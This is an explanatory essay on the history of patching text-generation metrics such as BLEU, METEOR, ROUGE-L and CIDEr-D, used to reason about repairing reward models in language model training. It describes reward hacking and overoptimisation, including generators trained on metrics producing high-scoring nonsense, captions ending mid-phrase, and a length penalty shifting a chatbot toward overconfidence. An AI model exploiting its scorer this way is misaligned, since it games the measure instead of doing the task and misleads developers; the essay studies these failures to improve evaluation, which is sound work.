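# What the History of Patching Text Generation Metrics Predicts for Repairing Reward Models

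## How a score becomes a training target, and what it means to patch one

In automatic text evaluation, a program grades a machine-written translation, summary, image caption or chat reply in place of a human reader. Machine translation researchers adopted it widely after 2002, when the BLEU score gave them an inexpensive way to compare systems. From about 2015, researchers also trained neural text generators to do well on such scores, and some of the resulting systems produced text that read badly despite high scores. AI companies now train text generators in a similar way, using reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Reward models have weaknesses too, and developers repair them much as metric designers repaired theirs, by adding a term, subtracting a penalty, bringing in a second score or retraining. More than twenty years of repairs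 to text metrics offer evidence on whether such repairs remove a weakness or only shift it.

### Two kinds of scorer

A metric is a formula or model that scores a generated text, usually by comparing it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording the summary contains. Some later metrics are neural networks, such as BLEURT, which takes the generated text and the reference as input and estimates the grade a human rater would give. BLEURT was trained on human ratings of translations entered in the yearly WMT competition (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, 2021).

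A reward model needs no reference. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number. Paid labellers then saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one; the released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. Training adjusts the network until the preferred summary tends to get the higher number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

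P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% probability of being preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all pairs. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

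The labels need not come from people. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish human preferences, the preferences of an AI judge, and automatic checks such as unit tests, and they argue that all of these are lossy stand-ins for what developers want. Metrics are lossy stand-ins too. Like reward models, they reduce a many-sided judgement to one number. Developers check both kinds of scorer against human opinion on a limited sample of texts, but the scorers still give definite scores to texts unlike any in the sample.

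### Ways to push a score up

Optimisation here means any procedure that pushes outputs towards a higher score, by training or by selection. The policy is the text-generating model being optimised.

Conventional training teaches a generator to predict the next word of a human-written text, given the correct words so far. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that actual use differs in two ways. The generator has to build on its own earlier words, including its mistakes, and it is graded on the whole text. BLEU cannot directly replace the usual training loss because it counts matches, and counts provide no gradient for training the network.

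Policy gradient methods avoid this obstacle. The policy writes a complete text by sampling one word at a time, and the metric scores the result. If the score beats a baseline, the update makes the sampled words more probable; if it falls short, less probable. In the self-critical variant, the baseline is the score of the text the policy would write by always choosing the most likely word. Ranzato and colleagues started with a conventionally trained network because a random one would have some 10,000 words to choose from at every step. They applied the metric only to the end of each sentence at first, then gradually to more of it. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) reports that summarisers trained on ROUGE in the self-critical way beat conventional ones on ROUGE, but people found their summaries hard to read. Mixing the conventional loss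 back in gave more readable summaries that still scored higher on ROUGE than the conventional ones.

Minimum risk training is another way to reach the same end, and older statistical translation systems had already used it. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), the procedure samples up to 100 candidate translations of a sentence and gives each a loss, by default its negative BLEU score. The risk is the sum of these losses, each weighted by the candidate's probability under the current system, and training lowers it. The paper's worked example has three candidates with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give a risk of −0.50, and changing them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. The first candidate gains probability because it has the best score, whether or not it is the best translation.

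Best-of-n selection leaves the network's weights alone. The policy writes n responses, the scorer rates them, and only the top one goes out.

Using a metric to select among candidate translations is difficult because most metrics need a reference, and a new sentence has none. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by sampling many translations from the system, scoring each one against all the others as if they were references, and keeping the one with the highest average score. Freitag and colleagues used 1,000 samples per sentence, or about a million comparisons. Their results depended heavily on the metric. Professional translators gave better ratings to translations selected with BLEURT than to ordinary output. Selecting with YiSi, which compares words through neural representations of their meaning, raised the YiSi score for English to German from 85.3 to 86.0, but the translators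 marked more errors than in ordinary output (2.45 weighted points per segment against 2.03). For German to English, YiSi selection did slightly better than ordinary output.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the standard method for training a language model on a reward model. Its objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to find the policy π that maximises

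E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and is unrelated to the human-written references used in text metrics. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

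The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference policy produces some worthless kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model rates it 4 points above everything else. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces it about 5% of the time. With β = 0.5, it produces it about 75% of the time. Halving β can thus turn a rare kind of response that the reward model overrates into the policy's usual output. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a repair that stretches the scale of the scores without changing any ranking still changes what the policy writes.

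### Flaws, exploits and patches

A measurement flaw is a disagreement between a score and human judgement on ordinary text, and it exists whether or not anyone optimises the score. Stiennon and colleagues found one in their larger reward model, which was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary and also made it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

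An exploit is a kind of output that scores well, that people judge bad, and that optimisation drives a system towards. A flaw in a scorer need not lead to an exploit. In the simplest case, which Wahi (2026) gives in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a scorer rates every text too high by the same amount, and picking the top-scoring text still picks the best one. An exploit also need not make the work worse. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic revision of the prompt raised one of an AI judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

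A patch is a change to a score that aims to fix a known measurement flaw or block a known exploit. These two aims are easy to confuse in the history of metrics. The neural metrics BLEURT and COMET fix a measurement flaw, since they agree with human ratings more closely than BLEU does, but that agreement doesn't show that they are harder to exploit once a system trains on them.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, classify what a patch can do. They compare a policy optimised against the old score with one optimised against the patched score, and look at two things: true quality, and the features, other than the targeted one, that the scorer may wrongly reward. In slightly simplified form:

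| Outcome of the patch | True quality | Other wrongly rewarded features |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit removed | Rises | Unchanged |
| Exploit moved | Falls or stays level | At least one shifts |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
| No effect | Stays level | Unchanged |

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a moved exploit. In their demonstration, a length penalty cut a chatbot's average response from 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Overcorrection happens when the patch penalises good text that shares the targeted feature, such as a long answer to a question that needs one. In the mixed case, which is the most easily mistaken for a clean repair, quality rises while another exploit grows.

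To tell these outcomes apart, developers need a held-out judge, either human raters or a score that played no part in training, to evaluate what the newly optimised system writes. More commonly, they compare the score with human opinion before and after the patch on an audit set, which is a fixed collection of texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can separate the outcomes. Agreement can depend on which model wrote the texts. In the older summarisation study, ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from conventionally trained models, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the pairs came from a model trained on human feedback.

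Held-out judges also have weaknesses. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that selecting outputs with a single metric raised scores on that metric and similar ones, but human raters saw no improvement over picking the most likely word at each step. A second metric is therefore weak evidence if it resembles the first. Human judgments are also noisy. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, so a small human study can easily miss a real decline.

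### The overoptimisation curve

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. When they used ROUGE for best-of-n selection, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

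Tracing the full curve with human labels would have cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and turned down. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

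best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a stands for the early gain and b for the damage that builds up with distance. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers settled on that formula with values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A KL penalty, in their setup, did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done, though they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

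Gao and colleagues also considered why the curve turns. Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain it, because selecting on quality plus well-behaved noise makes selection less efficient but never lowers expected quality. They attributed most of the decline to policies moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their experiment leaves out labelling error, because it defined the gold model's labels as correct, while human labellers can prefer an answer that only looks right.

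In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the curve to the amount of preference data. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons therefore raises that gain by only about 12%.

### The main text metrics by date

- BLEU (2002): word sequences shared with reference translations, with a penalty for short output.
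- METEOR (2005): word matches, with more weight on how much of the reference the translation covers.
- CIDEr and CIDEr-D (2014): for image captions, overlap that favours informative words; the D version adds guards against gaming.
- SPICE (2016): for captions, agreement on objects, their attributes and their relations.
- SPIDEr (2016): SPICE and CIDEr combined, which *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) introduced as a training target.
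- BLEURT (2020): a neural network that predicts human ratings from the candidate and the reference.
- COMET (2020): a similar network that also reads the source sentence.
- CLIPScore (2021): for captions, a neural comparison of the caption with the image itself, without a reference.

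## BLEU and METEOR: counting matching words, then rewarding coverage

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, grades a translation by its n-grams, the runs of n consecutive words in it. For each length from one word to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference. Matches of single words suggest that the content is right, and longer matches suggest that the wording is natural. The full score is

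BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the four precisions, and BP is a penalty for short output. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. The metric adds up the matches over an entire test set before dividing. A single sentence often has no four-word match, and one zero precision makes the product zero.

BLEU's designers built in two patches before anyone had tuned a system to the metric. The first is clipping, which caps the credit for an n-gram at the number of times it occurs in a reference. Suppose a system translates a sentence as "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the unclipped precision is 7/7. But "the" occurs there only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7. This output would fail even without clipping, because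 the reference never contains "the the". Clipping matters more when a system repeats a phrase from the reference. "Is on the mat is on the mat" scores 0.69 without clipping and 0.37 with it.

The second patch is the brevity penalty. Precision takes no account of what a translation leaves out, so "is on the mat" has a perfect precision at every length even though the cat is missing. The obvious remedy would be to measure recall, the share of the reference that the translation covers. Recall is hard to define when there are several references with different wordings, so BLEU compares lengths instead:

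BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the references, using the reference closest in length to each output sentence. The output "is on the mat" has four words and its reference has six, so the penalty lowers its score from 1 to 0.61. BLEU's designers presented the penalty as a way to prevent cheating.

### Scrambled sentences with equal scores

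BLEU checks word order only within short n-grams. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated how freely a translation can be reordered without lowering its score. One can cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in a reference, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. A translation of k words with b matching pairs has k − b such pieces, so at least (k − b)! orderings score no worse.

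Their example is a translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, so it can be reordered in (18 − 10)! = 40,320 ways without lowering its BLEU score. One of these orderings starts "which will he was, when taken". Some sentences from a leading system in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such orderings. Words that match nothing can also be replaced without lowering the score, so "black" and "helicopters" could stand in for "when" and "taken".

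BLEU's inability to distinguish these scrambled versions from the original is a large measurement flaw, but it does not necessarily lead to an exploit. Optimising for BLEU does not favour the scrambled versions, because they score the same as the original, and other parts of a translation system favour fluent word order. Callison-Burch and colleagues themselves considered BLEU an acceptable target for setting a system's parameters until a better metric was available.

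They were more worried about comparisons between different kinds of system. In the 2005 evaluation, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, but it ranked sixth by BLEU score. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result. Across all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning was preserved. Without the human-edited entry, it explained 87%. The other six were statistical systems of one type, and most had been tuned on BLEU. An audit set containing only their output would have made BLEU look more reliable than it was.

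### METEOR and the weight on recall

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to agree more closely with human judgement than BLEU. They listed four weaknesses of BLEU, none of which involved systems learning to game the score: it lacks recall, it measures grammar only indirectly through long n-grams, it does not pair up individual words, and its geometric mean makes scores for single sentences unreliable.

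METEOR first aligns the translation with the reference, pairing each word with at most one word on the other side. It begins with identical words, then pairs remaining words that share a stem ("computer" and "computers"), and then pairs synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Where several alignments are possible, it takes the one with the fewest crossing lines. Precision P is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that have one. METEOR combines them as

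Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs that are contiguous in both texts, and applies a penalty for fragmentation:

Penalty = 0.5 · (chunks / matches)³

Score = Fmean · (1 − Penalty)

For example, the translation "the president spoke to the audience" matches the reference "the president then spoke to the audience" in six words and two chunks. Precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and the penalty is under 2%, so the score is about 0.85. With several references, METEOR scores the translation against each one and keeps the highest score.

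As intended, METEOR matched human ratings more closely than BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.964 across seven Chinese-to-English systems, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.941. The fragmentation penalty added little, raising the correlation from 0.952 to 0.964 across systems and by less than 0.01 on individual sentences. The rated translations came from ordinary systems and probably included little of the badly scrambled text that a stricter penalty would have caught.

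Because it weights recall so heavily, METEOR penalizes short output much more than long output. A translation that reproduces half of the reference and adds nothing gets an Fmean of 0.53. One that reproduces the whole reference and adds as many useless words as the reference has words gets 0.91. BLEU would give the first about 0.37 and the second a little under 0.5.

### Tuning translation systems to a metric

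Statistical translation systems, the standard kind before neural networks, assembled sentences from a large table of phrase translations. They ranked candidate sentences by a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of each phrase translation, the fluency of the sentence according to a language model, and the number of words. From 2003, developers usually set the weights by minimum error rate training (MERT), which generates a list of candidates for each sentence in a tuning set, searches for weights that rank candidates with high metric scores first, and repeats with the new weights. One of the weights typically applies to the number of words, so tuning on a metric that favors shorter or longer translations can easily change their length.

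Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned the same systems to many metrics and asked people to compare the results. They noted that tuning to BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably produce extremely short translations, and that METEOR's usual settings favour longer translations than other metrics do. When they tuned their Chinese-to-English system to METEOR, its translations needed 84.7 word edits per 100 reference words to match a reference, compared with 76.8 for BLEU. Giving precision and recall equal weight in METEOR lowered this to 74.9.

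On 200 Chinese sentences, human evaluators had no reliable preference between the systems tuned to BLEU and to standard METEOR. On 200 Arabic sentences, they chose the BLEU-tuned system 62% of the time over one tuned to a version of METEOR whose parameters its developers had fitted to human rankings. The system tuned to the equal-weight version scored much better than the standard METEOR system on other metrics, but people preferred its translations only 54.5% of the time for Chinese and 51.5% for Arabic, which could be chance. Cer and colleagues also tested TERp, an edit-counting metric that had agreed with human judgement better than BLEU in earlier evaluations. For Chinese, people preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one, 57.5% to 42.5%, and for Arabic there was no real difference. The researchers concluded that tuning to a metric that agrees better with people does not necessarily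 produce better translations.

METEOR's developers reached a similar view a year later. Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, released separate versions of the metric for evaluating systems and for tuning them. The evaluation versions had parameters fitted to human judgements. The tuning version weighted precision and recall equally, and it weighted function words such as "the" the same as content words. On Urdu-to-English news, the results were as follows:

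| Metric used for tuning | BLEU | Edits per 100 reference words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.67 | 72.5 |
| Meteor, fitted to human rankings | 19.28 | 94.6 |
| Meteor, balanced for tuning | 24.89 | 69.5 |

Denkowski and Lavie explained that an unbalanced metric guides the search towards pathological translations, and said the balanced version was much harder to game. However, no people rated the tuned translations, so the support for this patch comes from other metrics. The BLEU-tuned baseline was also weak, since a system tuned to edit counts beat it on BLEU.

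A metric that agrees better with human judgments can also be better for tuning. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) simplified BLEU and reported that the improvements carried over to a system tuned on their new version. The Meteor results show only that a developer cannot assume this will happen.

### A repair to BLEU that shortened translations

A later change to BLEU shows how one patch can undo another. MERT could handle only a small number of weights, so researchers developed pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) for systems with thousands. PRO learns from pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence, so it needs sentence-level scores, but ordinary BLEU gives zero to any sentence without a four-word match. The usual remedy, BLEU+1, adds one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams in each precision.

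Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, found that tuning a system on BLEU+1 can make its translations too short. The extra match raises precision more for short sentences. Two matches out of four rise from 0.50 to 0.60, while ten out of twenty rise only to 0.52. BLEU+1 raises the precisions but not the brevity penalty, so the penalty carries less weight. A system can then score higher by leaving out words it is unsure of. In three Arabic-to-English tests, systems tuned with PRO produced translations 2% to 5% shorter than the references.

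To find out whether the score or the tuning method was responsible, Nakov and colleagues used BLEU+1 with MIRA, a tuning method that normally produces translations of the right length. MIRA's output also became too short. They then tried several repairs within PRO. The table gives the ratio of output length to reference length on the tuning data. For the third column, they swapped the tuning and test sets used in the second.

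| Score that PRO optimised | NIST data, four references | Recorded talks, one reference | Talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU+1, with one word added to the reference length | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| BLEU+1, with a bonus for exceeding the reference length | 0.992 | 1.024 | 1.033 |
| BLEU over a running collection of sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

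Adding a word to the reference length restored much of the balance and improved BLEU on the test data by 0.04 to 0.65 points. The bonus for length worked well on the first dataset, but it made the translations of talks too long and lowered BLEU by up to 0.71 points. Systems tuned to ordinary BLEU with MERT came within 0.5% of the reference length on all three tuning sets, so the original brevity penalty was adequate under that kind of optimisation. The problem returned when researchers changed the precision half of the formula without adjusting the brevity penalty. All of these comparisons used BLEU scores, so they don't show whether readers would have noticed the difference.

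Bad output after tuning can also come from the tuning method. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, found that when they tuned only on longer sentences, PRO began producing very long strings of garbage. By the third round, the bad examples it was learning from averaged 261 words, against about 53 for the references. PRO selects the pairs with the largest difference in score, and pairs containing garbage always differ widely, so they soon crowded out the useful ones. MIRA used the same BLEU+1 score and was unaffected. The earlier repair to the score helped only slightly. Excluding pairs that differed by more than five words in length solved the problem and raised BLEU on the test data from 44.7 to 48.1.

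### Metrics as rewards for storytelling

A statistical translation system could choose only among candidates built from its phrase table, and a language model helped to rank them. Neural text generators have more freedom, because policy gradient training can change the probability of any word at any point. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, applied this training to visual storytelling, in which a system writes a short story about five photographs. They took a conventionally trained network and trained it further on one metric at a time.

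Besides BLEU and METEOR, they used CIDEr, a captioning metric, and ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE metrics that Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in 2004. The basic version, ROUGE-N, measures recall by dividing the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. It divides the length of that series by the length of the reference to get recall, and by the length of the output to get precision. The score is a weighted mean of the two.

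These were the results on the test stories, with each metric on a scale where higher is better:

| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional training) | 62.3 | 38.2 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 38.0 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 35.0 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 18.5 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
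| CIDEr | 61.9 | 37.8 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

(BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 use n-grams of up to one, two and four words.)

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score by more than five points but produced nonsense. One story began "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and ended with variations on "The and it were to be the". Training on ROUGE-L raised that score by four points and produced a story that kept repeating "we the was a. and to the." Even crude metrics were useful here as held-out checks, because drops in BLEU-4 and CIDEr exposed both failures.

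Training on BLEU changed almost nothing, but this is weak evidence that BLEU resists exploitation, because a network that learns little from a score will not learn to exploit it. Two people can tell very different stories about the same photographs, and Wang and colleagues found that many sensible stories had a BLEU-3 score close to zero, including a coherent but dull account of a good meal at a restaurant. They concluded that long matches were too rare for BLEU to guide the network usefully.

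The researchers also showed crowd workers a machine-written story next to a human one and asked which was human. Workers picked the machine's story 22.4% of the time for the conventional network, 23.4% after training on BLEU and 13.8% after training on CIDEr. The CIDEr result suggests serious damage, although no metric in the table had moved by more than 0.6 points. A second test contradicts it. Workers compared each system with one trained on a learned reward, and the CIDEr-trained stories did slightly better than the conventional ones. No workers rated the stories from METEOR or ROUGE-L training, but the examples are clearly poor.

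### Why the nonsense scored well

ROUGE-L ignores gaps between matching words, which makes common words very valuable. Suppose the reference is "The food was a treat, and we went to the park". The meaningless string "the was a and to the" has perfect precision and a recall of 6/11, because all six of its words occur in the reference in that order. Almost any English story will contain a similar series, so a network can score well without using the photographs. In the example, only two pairs of neighbouring words match, "was a" and "to the", and no three-word sequence does, which fits the pattern of BLEU scores in the ROUGE-L row. The 2018 survey of neural summarisation reported that summarisers trained on ROUGE scored well but produced summaries that were hard to read, which is a milder form of this failure.

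METEOR penalises gaps and disorder, but only mildly. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the string "cat on mat the is the" contains every word in a jumbled order. Its Fmean is 1, and the fragmentation penalty takes away half, the maximum, so it scores 0.5. "A cat lay on a rug" is grammatical and close in meaning, but it shares only "cat" and "on" with the reference and scores 0.17. Training on METEOR would push a system towards the jumble. Training on BLEU would favour neither, because both score zero for sharing no pair of adjacent words with the reference.

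The policy can also avoid most of the penalty. The ratio of chunks to matches is cubed, so if the matches come in pairs such as "to be" and "in the", the penalty falls from 50% to about 6%. Because METEOR gives recall a high weight, the policy can then add more common words, some of which may match, with little loss of score. The METEOR row of the table is consistent with this explanation. BLEU-1 rose by almost six points, which means that more single words matched, while BLEU-4 fell by half.

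Wang and colleagues did not specify which version of METEOR they used, and the details vary between versions. For English, the version that Denkowski and Lavie fitted to human rankings gives content words three times the weight of function words, and its penalty is 0.6 · (chunks / matches)^0.2. The penalty is larger in this version, but nearly all text receives most of it. Breaking five-word chunks into two-word chunks lowers the score by only about 15%, so good word order still raises the score only a little.

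The features that brought METEOR closer to human judgement are largely the ones that made it exploitable. Giving credit for single words and weighting recall heavily helped it rank real translations, because those were already mostly in sentences and differed in how much of the meaning they covered. But a policy trained on METEOR can score well by covering the right words without forming sentences. BLEU requires exact phrase matches, so it underrates good paraphrases, but it also gives no credit for a jumble of common words. METEOR agreed with human raters better than BLEU did and was still easier to exploit, so agreement on ordinary output is weak evidence of how well a metric will work as a training target.

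## CIDEr and CIDEr-D: a metric patched against gaming before release

The jumbles of common words that scored well on METEOR and ROUGE-L in the storytelling experiment earned CIDEr scores near zero, because CIDEr gives very little credit for words such as "the". In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) chose this weighting for another reason. They wanted to measure how closely an image caption matches what most people would write about the picture, and earlier studies had found that BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly with human judgement of captions. The researchers then considered how a system might cheat the metric, and released a second version, CIDEr-D, with three guards against gaming.

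### Measuring consensus

CIDEr reduces each word to its stem and lists the caption's n-grams of one to four words. Each n-gram k in a caption s gets a weight:

g_k(s) = (k's share of the n-grams in s) · log(number of images / number of images with k in a reference)

This is TF-IDF weighting, which search engines use to find the words that set a document apart. In a dataset of 5,000 images, the logarithm is 0 for a word that occurs in the references for every image, so that word adds nothing to the score, and 4.6 for a word that occurs in the references for 50 images.

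The weights for n-grams of one length form a vector, gⁿ. CIDEr compares the vectors of the caption c and a reference sⱼ by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they share nothing. It then averages over all m references:

CIDErₙ(c, S) = (1/m) · Σⱼ [gⁿ(c) · gⁿ(sⱼ)] / [‖gⁿ(c)‖ · ‖gⁿ(sⱼ)‖]

The final CIDEr score is the mean over the four n-gram lengths. METEOR uses only the best-matching reference, so a caption can score well by resembling one unusual description, whereas under CIDEr it has to resemble most of the references.

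To test the metric, the researchers collected 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 photographs. Crowd workers saw one of these descriptions and two candidate captions, and chose the caption more similar to the description. Repeating this across the descriptions gave a winner for each pair of captions. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each metric picked the same winner as the workers.

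| Candidates | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions of the image | 64.8 | 66.3 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| Two human captions, one of another image | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| One human, one machine | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
| Two machine captions | 63.6 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 72.2 |

CIDEr did best on the two hard comparisons but worst at distinguishing human captions from machine ones. The paper's headline comparison, 84% for CIDEr against 76% for BLEU and 74% for ROUGE, overstates CIDEr's advantage because CIDEr had 48 references per image and the other two had 5. With 5 references, METEOR did better than CIDEr on these photographs.

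### Three guards against gaming

Vedantam and colleagues included a short section on "gameability", in which the third guard answers a weakness in the second.

The first change in CIDEr-D was to remove stemming, because plain CIDEr treats "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" as the same word and so doesn't penalize a system for choosing the wrong form.

CIDEr-D's second guard multiplies each comparison score by a penalty that depends on the difference in length between the caption and the reference. Without it, a long caption can score well by repeating the words that the system is most sure of, because a cosine ignores the length of a vector. Suppose "canoe" is the only informative word in the reference, and a caption contains "canoe" and one wrong word of equal weight. The cosine for single words is 0.71. If the caption uses "canoe" three times, the cosine rises to 0.95.

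A system could meet that penalty by repeating confident words until the caption reached the right length, so the researchers added clipping, as in BLEU. The surplus occurrences earn nothing but still count in the denominator. In the canoe example, clipping lowers the score of the repetitive caption from 0.95 to 0.32. The full formula is

CIDEr-Dₙ(c, S) = (10/m) · Σⱼ e^(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / 2σ²) · [min(gⁿ(c), gⁿ(sⱼ)) · gⁿ(sⱼ)] / [‖gⁿ(c)‖ · ‖gⁿ(sⱼ)‖]

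where l is length in words and σ = 6. The exponent is the squared difference in length divided by 72. A difference of 2 words leaves 95% of the score, 6 words leave 61%, and 12 words leave 14%. The factor of 10 only changes the scale. Papers usually multiply by a further 100, so the maximum is 1,000, and good systems score a little over 100.

The guards changed little on ordinary captions, where CIDEr-D's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with plain CIDEr's. But the researchers trained no system on either version, so they argued that CIDEr-D is more robust to gaming without testing it. They made CIDEr-D available on the MS COCO evaluation server, where research groups compete for the highest score on the main captioning dataset.

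### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, turned CIDEr-D into a training target. For each sampled caption w, their method changes the network in the direction

(r(w) − r(ŵ)) · ∇ log p(w)

Here r is the CIDEr-D score, p(w) is the probability the network assigns to the caption, and r(ŵ) is the self-critical baseline, which is the score of the caption the network produces by choosing the most likely word at each step. The self-critical method doesn't need the extra component that earlier policy gradient systems had to train to estimate the baseline.

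Self-critical sequence training raised the best CIDEr score on the MS COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. Wang and Chan (2019) point out in *Describing like Humans* that training on CIDEr also raised the other metrics, while training on those metrics did not raise CIDEr. The method had become the standard way to train captioners by 2020, when Luo published *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*. Luo sampled five captions per image and compared each one's score with the average of the other four, which raised one network's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used a version of the method with CIDEr as the reward.

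### Captions that stop in mid-phrase

The first exploit appeared while Rennie and colleagues were developing the method. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains in score, despite CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured how often its own self-critical systems produced captions that stopped in mid-phrase. Conventional training produced none. After training on CIDEr, 46.4% of one system's captions and 43.7% of another's ended this way. The caption "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, far above the average. Trimming the endings lowered the first system's score from 101.8 to 96.1. That system had scored 89.8 before training on CIDEr, so the fragments accounted for nearly half of the gain.

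A phrase like "with a" occurs in many captions, so it is likely to match a reference caption. Completing the phrase means naming an object, and a wrong guess would lower the score. The length penalty may add a small incentive to include the phrase, because its two words can raise the multiplier from 0.95 to 1 when a caption is two words short.

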